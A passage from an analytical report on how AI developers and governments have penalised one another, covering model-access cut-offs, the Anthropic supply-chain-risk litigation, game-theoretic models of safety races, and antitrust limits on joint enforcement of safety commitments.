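*Deliberative Curation*, the protocol for shared knowledge bases described earlier, lets the agents themselves judge. A new entry goes in if nobody objects within a few hours. If somebody objects, established agents may debate the entry and then vote, and votes from agents with better reputations count more. An unclear result goes to an arbiter, who checks whether the process was fair, and a contested ruling goes to a human.

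| | Reputation-weighted reports | Governance graph | Knowledge-base protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises a case | Any agent | Software | Agents with a sufficient record |
| Who judges | A small language model | Fixed formulas | Voting agents, then an arbiter |
| Who pays for checking | The platform, for each check | The platform, every round | The agents that review |
| Penalty for a false accusation | Lower reputation | None, as agents can't accuse | Lower reputation |
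| Correction of a mistake | None after removal | Penalties end after clean conduct or a set time | New reviewers, an arbiter, then a human |

Fixed formulas are easy to apply and treat every firm alike, but they suit only conduct that a platform can measure. A platform cannot determine from sales figures, for example, whether an advertisement is deceptive. Firms can also abuse formulas in a subtler way. A firm can make its rival look dominant in a product by producing less of that product, although the firm then looks more specialised too.

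Voting agents can handle questions that need judgement, but they may copy one another, so the protocol hides votes until voting closes. In a simulation of 100 scripted agents, 82.6 percent of the entries it accepted were good, compared with 79.1 percent under a simple majority vote. With more hostile agents, the figures were 80.7 and 74.0 percent. Showing votes during voting lowered the protocol's share of good entries by more than eight points in both cases, a larger drop than removing reputation weights caused. That result depends on the script, which made a tenth of the agents always copy the voter with the best reputation, and language models may copy more or less.

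In Ye and Steinhardt's design, an agent's reputation depends on the verifier's verdict, while a reviewer in the protocol's simulation usually gains reputation by voting with the weighted majority. If most reviewers run on the same model and make the same mistakes, a reviewer that votes correctly against them loses influence. The protocol partly offsets this by rewarding agents that successfully challenge accepted entries.

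Reputation seems most useful when there is little evidence. *Deliberative Curation* replayed human ratings from Community Notes, a system in which users of the social network X rate proposed corrections to posts. For notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the paper's reputation-weighted protocol matched the system's decision 99.5 percent of the time, and a simple majority matched it 98.0 percent of the time. For notes with more than 200 ratings, the protocol did worse than the majority, matching 95.0 percent of decisions compared with 98.2 percent. A platform could reasonably weight reports by reputation when one or two agents have complained and count them equally when a hundred have.

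Checking reports takes resources. With the specially trained agents, the escalating rule used 24 percent less verification than checking every report in the advertising setting and 37 percent less in the chatbot setting, but 6 percent more in the fishing setting. The protocol leaves the checking to reviewers and rewards them with reputation. An agent with more computing power can review more entries and so gain more influence over who gets penalised. A platform might instead charge a small fee for rejected reports, though this would discourage honest reporters with little money.

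The knowledge-base protocol has the most thorough way to correct mistakes. Reviewers who accepted an entry can't judge later challenges to it, and each agent can file only a limited number of challenges per period. For urgent harm, such as leaked personal data, any agent can ask a moderator to hide an entry while others review it. If the request is groundless, the entry becomes visible again and the sender loses more reputation than for an ordinary failed challenge. The wrongly accused contributor loses a little time, whereas a compliant agent removed in Ye and Steinhardt's simulation never returns. The governance graph falls between these two because its penalties end, but a firm can't defend itself by arguing that it specialises only because its costs are lower, and the routes back from a penalty don't appear to refund fines already paid.

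These designs can be combined. A platform could apply formulas to the conduct it records itself, accept reputation-weighted reports about everything else, and send appeals to agents that played no part in the first decision. Ye and Steinhardt note that nobody yet knows whether combining them would let one tool make up for another's failures or give attackers more to exploit.

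## Penalties AI developers have imposed on one another

No platform takes reports about AI developers and applies a schedule of penalties to them, but developers sell their models to other companies, including competitors, and can punish a customer by refusing to supply it. Anthropic did this to three companies between June 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI announced its own cut-off in August 2026 but later withdrew it.

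### Three cut-offs by Anthropic

Windsurf makes a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several developers' models. In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had given the company less than five days' notice that it was withdrawing nearly all the Claude 3 capacity Windsurf bought directly. Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for that capacity. It had to find Claude capacity through other suppliers, and it offered its users a discount on a Google model.

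Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. If so, cutting off access to Claude cost Anthropic little, since it could sell the same capacity to someone else.

Anthropic didn't accuse Windsurf of breaking any norm, so restricting its access to Claude was a refusal to deal, not a sanction. Windsurf's planned sale to OpenAI then fell through. Cognition bought Windsurf in July and announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again. The change of owner restored access, though nobody had stated it as a condition.

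The second case did involve an alleged breach. Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude's API, the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products or train competing models. In its public statement, Anthropic gave no details of what OpenAI's staff had done.

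OpenAI replied that developers routinely test each other's models to measure progress and improve safety. It called the decision disappointing and pointed out that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic answered that it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. The two accounts are compatible, because a developer can use the same access to compare Claude's answers with GPT's and to have Claude write code for a rival product. Only the usage records could show which OpenAI had done.

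OpenAI's loss was probably modest, since it had its own coding models. Anthropic lost one customer's fees. OpenAI did not retaliate, and later that month the two companies published safety tests that each had run on the other's models.

In January 2026, xAI staff found that Claude had stopped responding in the coding tool Cursor. In an internal message that journalists obtained, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told them that, according to Cursor, this was a new policy Anthropic was enforcing against all its major competitors. He expected productivity to suffer but thought the loss would push xAI to develop its own coding products. That reaction limits what losing access can achieve as a penalty, because a target that builds a substitute has less to fear from later cut-offs.

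### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

OpenAI explained its own cut-off much more fully. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control, and OpenAI chose the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days. Cursor would keep the existing models until the cut-off but get no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

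OpenAI's reason was that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It cited two earlier breaches by companies that now belong to SpaceX. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. xAI's breach involved distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

Cursor itself had done neither of these things, and OpenAI praised its team. OpenAI may have been punishing Cursor for its new owner's conduct. The feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, lends this some support, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Musk had once cut OpenAI off in a similar way. Alternatively, OpenAI may have been guarding against a breach that hadn't happened yet. This fits the contract better, because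 the clause applies when the company changes hands, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI accounted for only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were talking. Musk wrote that he couldn't care less.

If Truell's figure is right, the threat was weak. Suppose five of every 100 Cursor users rely on OpenAI's models, and after a cut-off four of them switch to another model within Cursor and one leaves. Cursor would lose one customer, while OpenAI would lose the business of the four who switched and perhaps that of the fifth. The actual losses would have been smaller for both companies, because users could still connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor.

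OpenAI acknowledged that the cut-off would most affect programmers who use its models in Cursor. Under the rules on countermeasures between states, this harm to third parties would count against the cut-off.

The cut-off never took place. At the 12 November deadline, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new one, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. It therefore has access to more of OpenAI's models than it did before the dispute.

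It is unclear whether the threat worked. OpenAI says the agreement includes stronger protections on how others can use its models and their outputs, but neither company has published them. OpenAI obtained the assurance it had said it lacked if those protections are strict, but it backed down if they are a formality. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that the financial terms are also undisclosed. Clubic repeats unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent it computing power.

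The two companies dropped a threat that would have hurt them both if carried out, as one would expect from Farrell and Maskin's work on renegotiation. The next partner to receive such a notice from OpenAI may well assume the deadline is negotiable.

### How predictable the cut-offs were

The table applies the five tests of predictability to each case:

| Target | Announced | Defined trigger | Scheduled size | Same for everyone | Stated end |
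|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | no | no | no | unclear | no |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | yes, in the terms of service | partly, as "competing" is broad | no | unclear | no |
| xAI, January 2026 | partly, as the terms were public but the policy was new | partly | no | reportedly, for major competitors | no |
| Cursor, August 2026 | yes, in the contract | yes, a change of control | partly, as the contract capped the notice | no | no |

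OpenAI's notice to Cursor was the most predictable of these penalties, but the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel without requiring it to. Cursor's owners could foresee that any sale would put their access to OpenAI's models at risk, but not whether a particular buyer would lead OpenAI to cancel. OpenAI presumably wouldn't have cancelled over a buyer it trusted.

None of the suppliers said when its cut-off would end. Windsurf regained access after changing owners, Cursor kept its access by negotiating, and OpenAI kept an exception for testing. Suppliers have an understandable reason to avoid fixed terms, since they can't foresee everything a competitor might do with their models. But a company that doesn't know what would restore its access has little reason to change its behavior and may well look for another supplier instead.

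### Shared norm, contract term or competition

The ban on using a model to build competing ones is the best candidate for a shared industry norm. Anthropic's terms include it, and OpenAI remarked in its notice that xAI's own terms resemble the terms xAI had violated. A company that forbids others to copy its models can hardly claim to be unaware that other developers object to copying too.

Similar contracts don't quite make a norm, though, because developers would also have to expect one another to comply. xAI's admitted breach suggests that some comply only when it suits them. Each developer wants the ban to protect its own models but gains by ignoring the bans that protect other developers' models.

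The ban also protects the companies that wrote it. It may encourage research, since a developer has less reason to spend billions on a model that others can copy cheaply. But it lets a supplier keep customers from becoming rivals, which harms people who would have bought from those rivals. Even if every developer accepted the ban, enforcing it could still be unfair to outsiders, which is also a concern in competition law.

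Competitive motives played a larger part in some cases than in others. Kaplan openly cited competition to explain the Windsurf decision. Anthropic based its case against OpenAI on a contract term, but it acted about a week before OpenAI released GPT-5, and the two companies sell competing coding tools. If Cursor's account of the January policy was correct, xAI lost access because it was a major competitor, regardless of what its staff were doing with Claude. But Anthropic kept selling to Cursor after Cursor released its own coding model in October 2025, so competing with Anthropic wasn't always enough to lose access.

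The Cursor dispute supports both competition and distrust as explanations for OpenAI's conduct. According to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the withdrawal made access to models a means of competing and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. But if OpenAI had only wanted to weaken a rival tool, it probably would not have supplied Cursor with Astra three months later. Distrust better explains the August notice, but it explains the December agreement only if the new protections are real or if money mattered more to OpenAI than its distrust.

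In July 2026 a customer cut off its supplier when Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, banned its staff from using Anthropic's tools. Anthropic probably lost few sales, because since September 2025 it had refused to serve companies under majority Chinese ownership. Alibaba's programmers lost tools that some of them evidently still used or might have used.

Whether the ban was a sanction depends on its motive. A company worried about sending its code to an American competitor would impose the same ban on a supplier that had broken no norm. If Alibaba was responding to Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese companies, the ban was retaliation. The five tests hardly apply, because the ban governed Alibaba's own employees and did not require Anthropic to do anything.

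### When the government did the punishing

In early 2026 the US government imposed a much heavier penalty on Anthropic than any developer had imposed on another. Anthropic had refused to let the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security on 27 February and 3 March. They also ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

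A buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can stop buying. If the department had done only that, it would have been declining to deal. Its ban went further because it made contractors, who were third parties, withdraw their business from the supplier too.

The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts. The judge in California provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March. The ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, found that Anthropic had received no notice and no chance to respond, which probably violated its right to due process. The department had also ignored safeguards that Congress requires before such a designation, including a requirement to consider less intrusive measures. The judge took account of outside parties' warnings that the penalty would discourage open discussion of AI safety.

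In her final decision, on 27 August, she dismissed the government's evidence, writing that "the record is slim." According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the designation was invalid under the first law and was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the use of AI.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the second law. In April it declined to suspend the designation. In an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges noted that the department had been using Claude in connection with military operations since 2024. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

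The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on two incidents. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it refused to answer, and Anthropic had complained that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent.

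Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that both courts worked from the same facts and record. Their conclusions differ as follows:

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can be a supply-chain risk | an adversary's | any person's |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | yes | no |
| Failure to follow the required procedure | unlawful | a harmless error |
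| Could a milder measure have been enough? | the department hadn't properly considered it | no |
| Why the government acted | to retaliate for public criticism | because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | permanent injunction | designation stands |

The first two differences come from the wording of the two laws, so both courts could be right about them. Their findings about the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Anthropic refused the contract term and publicly defended its refusal during the same dispute, so the timing can't show whether the government was punishing the refusal or the public defense.

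The breadth of the penalty is better evidence of the department's motive. A department that fears a model might fail during an operation has reason to remove it from military systems, but not to stop a contractor from using it for unrelated work. The wider measures therefore look more like retaliation than the exclusion from the department's own contracts does. The California court blocked the wider measures, while the D.C. Circuit allowed the exclusion.

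Both decisions remain in effect. The permanent injunction covers the first designation, while The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the second as binding. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

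The government had more authority to punish than any developer has, but it gave Anthropic less warning than OpenAI gave Cursor. A notice dated 3 March reached Anthropic on 4 March, and the formal determination did not arrive until 19 March. Anthropic could make the government produce its evidence and defend it in court. Windsurf had no such hearing, and its chief executive complained on social media.

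### No penalty for breaking a safety norm

No developer in these disputes punished another for skipping a safety test, releasing a dangerous model or breaking a safety promise. The closest case is OpenAI's notice to Cursor, which cited a new level of accountability for how customers use Astra. But OpenAI was worried about a customer breaching its terms, and it didn't accuse SpaceX of building or releasing unsafe models. In the 2025 dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI, safety came up mainly as a reason to keep some access open.

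The developer that received the heaviest penalty was punished for insisting on a restriction. On Anthropic's account, this resembles antisocial punishment. The government would answer that a supplier is a danger if its restrictions can interrupt a military operation.

Cutting off access is also a poor way to enforce safety norms. It works only against developers that depend on a rival's models, and the largest developers have their own. The contract terms that Anthropic and OpenAI invoked covered how customers use a supplier's models and set no conditions on how customers test their own.

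Incentives probably matter more. A developer that enforces its ban on copying loses sales but protects its own product, so the benefit can easily exceed the loss. If it cuts off a rival for skipping a safety test, it loses the same sales but shares the benefit with every other company and the public. This second-order free riding may explain why developers have given up sales to defend their own models but not to defend a common safety standard.

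## Whether developers could enforce safety commitments on each other

Developers that won't defend a common safety standard alone might agree in advance to enforce one on each other. They would first have to detect violations. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two developers each earn 3 per round if both take the agreed precautions and 1 if neither does. If only one skips the precautions, it earns 5.

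If a breach stays hidden for d rounds, the cheat earns 5 in each of them and 1 in every round afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5(1 − δ^d)/(1 − δ) + δ^d/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ^d ≥ 0.5

The discount factor δ must therefore be at least 0.5 if the rival finds out after one round, 0.71 after two, 0.84 after four and 0.94 after twelve.

Rivals could detect some breaches quickly. If a developer releases a model without outside testing, its rivals can ask the testers whether they evaluated it. Precautions during training, or while only the company's own staff use a model, are much harder to check, because the only visible sign of a breach may be that the next model is surprisingly good.

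### A lead that ends the contest

So far the rival can still punish the cheat once it finds out. Suppose instead that each hidden round gives the cheat a chance h of a lead so large that the rival can no longer respond. The cheat then goes on earning 5 for good, and cooperation needs

[δ(1 − h)]^d ≥ 0.5

The chance of such a lead lowers the cheat's effective discount factor from δ to δ(1 − h), because a punishment that may never arrive deters less. With δ = 0.95, the effect is large:

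| Chance of a decisive lead per hidden round | Effective δ | Longest delay at which cooperation survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 13 rounds |
| 5% | 0.90 | 6 rounds |
| 10% | 0.86 | 4 rounds |
| 20% | 0.76 | 2 rounds |

Nobody knows whether such a lead is possible in AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that developers are already using AI systems to build more capable ones faster, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. If each system speeds up work on the next, a small lead could grow. Cooperation could break down if developers believe such a lead is possible, even if it isn't.

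In this game, the penalty for skipping precautions is that the rival skips them too, which leaves the public with two careless developers instead of one. A better penalty would slow the offender down.

### Slowing down a careless developer

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studied penalties of this kind in a model of a technology race between two developers, lasting W rounds on average. In each round, a developer that takes precautions pays c and moves at speed 1, while one that skips them pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s. The two share a market benefit b every round in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first takes a prize B. A developer that wins by skipping precautions loses everything with probability p_r, the risk of disaster. Over time, developers copy the strategies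 of those who earn more.

In the main example, b is 4, c is 1, W is 100 and B is 10,000. The prize is thus worth 100 per round, so nearly everything depends on who finishes first. Let s be 1.5. Two careful developers then average about 50 each per round, while two careless ones finish sooner and average about 75(1 − p_r). The pair does better with precautions when

50 > 75(1 − p_r)

or when the risk of disaster is above 33 percent. But a careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness keeps spreading until the risk reaches 78 percent. Between those two figures, both developers would gain from a rule that neither has a reason to follow.

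Copying a rival's last move, as in tit-for-tat, doesn't make the race any safer, because the rival only has to win once. Taking away a careless developer's earnings for each round in which it is caught also makes little difference, because those earnings are tiny compared with the prize for winning. A fine based on a company's current revenue could be just as ineffective if the company expects to dominate a market.

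Penalties that reduce a careless developer's speed do work. The punisher gives up some of its own speed to impose them, for instance by refusing to collaborate with the offender on research. Suppose both lose the same amount of speed. By Han and colleagues' formula, punishers then tend to displace careless developers at these levels of risk:

| Speed that each side loses | Risk of disaster above which punishers prevail |
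|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.75 | 67% |
| 1.125 | 56% |
| 1.5 or more | 33% |

In the last row, the penalty stops both developers from ever finishing. It works across the whole range in which a rule is needed, even though the punisher also loses its chance at the prize. In ordinary public goods games, by contrast, punishment has to hurt the target much more than the punisher.

Second-order free riding also returns, because careful developers that never punish can gradually replace the punishers once nobody is careless.

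Punishment can also slow developers down when speed would be useful. If punishing cuts the punisher's speed from 1 to 0.7 and the target's from 1.5 to 0.5, the punisher wins the race. Punishing then benefits the punisher even when the risk of disaster is below 33 percent and both developers would have done better by going fast. Han and colleagues found that rewards, which speed up a careful rival, avoid this problem but usually do less to reduce carelessness in the range of risk where a rule is needed. They suggest using rewards while the risk is unknown and punishments once it is clearly high.

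Whether speed is useful below a 33 percent risk of disaster depends on whose losses are counted. In the model, a disaster wipes out the careless developer's gains and harms nobody else. If it also cost outsiders as much as the prize was worth, the threshold would fall to 17 percent, and an AI disaster could cost them far more. Punishers in the model also always know who skipped precautions, and they never punish a careful rival. Real developers would be tempted to punish careful rivals too, since slowing any competitor helps them win the race.

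Governments have harsher ways to slow each other down. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to dominating others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project, first by covert hacking and, if that fails, by bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think that fear of it already discourages states from trying. Critics, including analysts at the RAND Corporation, doubt that a state could tell when a rival was close enough to justify an attack, or that the damage would last. They also warn that an attack could start a war. Unlike a rule-based sanction, the threat has no agreed trigger, so a government couldn't be sure which projects would provoke an attack.

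### Penalties only for those who made a promise

Developers can avoid penalising useful speed if they punish only broken promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers that can promise each other, before the race starts, to take precautions. The promise binds them only if both make it. A developer that promises and then skips precautions can be slowed down, but one that refuses to promise can skip them without penalty.

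When the risk is low, most developers go fast and refuse to promise precautions, which is best for both developers. At moderate risk, the most successful developers make the promise, keep it and punish those who break it. At high risk, developers take precautions without a promise. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes violators instead.

At moderate risk, not every developer refuses to commit, partly because refusing brings no advantage, since a developer willing to promise also skips precautions when its rival won't commit. That can't be the whole explanation, because safety was about the same in a version where these developers took precautions even when their rivals wouldn't commit.

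Safety commitments are weak when developers can break them with little penalty. In the model, some developers promised and then cheated when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the target. Some would presumably do the same if they could hide breaches, but the model doesn't include that possibility. It also considers developers only in pairs. In a group of five, one developer's refusal to commit could release the other four from their promises, or leave them bound while it races ahead.

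### Two industries that policed themselves

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies came under pressure to show that they could operate safely. Their American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required all members to follow its codes on pollution, accidents and other hazards. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspections, and the association expelled nobody for ignoring the codes.

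In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared the pollution of members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with that of other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. They found no evidence that the programme had sped up improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. Because the programme had no penalties, a firm could join to benefit its reputation without changing its practices.

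Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) complicates this. They found that members' plants released about 16 percent more toxic air pollution than comparable plants, but that membership reduced accidents by roughly two thirds. One possible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and draws public attention, whereas pollution mostly harms other people and is easier to overlook. If so, AI developers might keep promises that protect their own systems from theft, but neglect those that protect only the public.

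The American nuclear industry did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the country's nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experts, including staff from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how the institute's president read out the grades at an annual meeting of the companies' chief executives. A poor grade embarrassed an executive in front of his peers and could lead the industry's own insurer to charge his company more.

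The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was the institute's hardest case. The institute criticised the plant for years with little result. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then told the owner's board that management had failed, and the company's top executives soon left.

Peer pressure among nuclear operators worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant. Rees stresses that the operators shared a fate, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. AI developers are partly in that position, but they compete for the same customers. Most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate territories, so they could help a struggling plant without losing customers to it. It is also hard to tell how much of the nuclear industry's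 improvement came from peer pressure, since regulators tightened their rules after Three Mile Island.

### When a joint penalty is an illegal boycott

Developers that jointly shut out an offender may break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight explain, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, meaning no benefit can excuse them. Courts judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to slow AI development could be illegal *per se* because it limits output.

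The leading case on boycotts involved a norm against copying. In the 1930s, American dress designers formed the Fashion Originators' Guild and refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies of their designs. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, audited its members' books, fined members who supplied a banned shop, and ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. Despite these procedures, the Supreme Court ruled the scheme illegal in 1941. The Court objected to a private group acting as a government, and said the scheme would have been illegal even if copying dresses had been unlawful.

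The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). A purchasing cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court held that such an expulsion isn't automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something competitors need. Several small developers could therefore probably expel a member from a shared testing project. The largest developers would run a much greater legal risk if they jointly refused to supply their models to a competitor, although that penalty would hurt more.

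A safety motive may not protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. A society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. One of the antitrust experts whose views are collected in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason courts may be unable to weigh safety against lost competition.

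Companies have more freedom when they act alone, because the law generally lets a company choose its customers. Anthropic and OpenAI could each independently cut off a competitor's access without raising the boycott problem. Competitors may also jointly ask the government to act against another company.

### Guidance from the antitrust agencies

In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, the agencies promised not to challenge most collaborations whose participants held no more than 20 percent of the market. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. In November, many of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce's survey were still asking for guidance. The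 old threshold would have been little use to the largest AI developers, since together they presumably hold far more than 20 percent of the market.

Officials have offered to talk with developers but have not offered an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, invited developers to bring him specific concerns, and that the department is considering new guidance. He pointed to a 2014 statement that cleared companies to share technical information about cyber threats. That statement gives much less support to agreeing on when to release a model than to exchanging warnings about a flaw in one.

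Even favorable guidance wouldn't stop other companies or customers from suing. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow down progress.

### The Senate's proposed exemption

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), could give developers firmer protection. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in July. It covers serious risks such as help with building weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, theft of a model by a hostile state, and loss of human control over an AI system.

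The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation from the antitrust laws:

- **Sharing:** Companies may exchange information or assistance about these risks in good faith.
- **Delay:** Companies may agree to delay or limit the development, testing, use or release of AI if their exclusive purpose is to reduce these risks. They must first send the Justice Department a written notice that describes the risk and the planned restriction.

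The companies would need to give notice of a delay but wouldn't need approval. In court, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if the agreement was reasonably likely to increase the risks overall. The public couldn't obtain the notices, which would make it harder for outsiders to check whether a safety pact was really a cartel.

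The bill doesn't mention penalties, and its treatment of boycotts is ambiguous. The exemption for sharing explicitly excludes boycotts, price fixing and dividing up a market, but the exemption for delays has no such exclusions. If three developers agreed to postpone a type of training and to cut off any member that went ahead, they could argue that the cut-off limits the "use" of AI, which the exemption for delays allows. A court might equally decide that the exemption protects only the delay and that ordinary antitrust law still applies to the cut-off. Developers would take a considerable risk by relying on the first reading.

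A similar House proposal appears narrower. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would protect exchanges of information to coordinate a delay, while the Senate bill expressly protects the agreement itself.

The Senate proposal's outcome was still undecided at the start of December 2026. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* repeats a Bloomberg report that lawmakers had added the exemption to the annual defence bill. Members of Congress were still pressing for additions to that bill in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

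### The cartel objection

Critics fear that an antitrust exemption would let the largest developers use safety rules against smaller ones. *The "Safety" Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors' models can clear it. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and compared them to digging a moat, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies share the concern.

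There are precedents for companies enforcing safety standards on each other. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer complained that the American Gas Association had refused its burner a seal of approval and that gas companies wouldn't supply gas to anyone who used it. The manufacturer said its burner was safer than approved ones and that its competitors took part in the decision. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed.

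Supporters of an antitrust exemption reply that legal uncertainty already prevents useful cooperation. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for a company's lawyers to let its researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere about a security problem without legal review, which small companies can least afford. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) likewise argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing that could reduce catastrophic risks.

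This reply is convincing about sharing information, although that may not require an exemption. OpenAI said in September that it needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Guidance from the agencies could reassure the lawyers, and the most common view among the Chamber of Commerce's experts was that the agencies should provide it and Congress should not create an exemption. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, but its members would probably welcome exemptions, so its interests don't obviously explain the result.

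The reply is much weaker as a defence of penalties. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A slowdown that developers enforced themselves would let them judge and punish their own competitors. A small developer would have less to fear if an independent body set the threshold, heard the evidence and decided the penalty, though that body would still need protection from the large companies that paid for it.

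### What happens when a developer breaks a 2026 promise

Developers made several public safety commitments in 2026. Few of them specify a penalty:

| Commitment | Who might detect a breach | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
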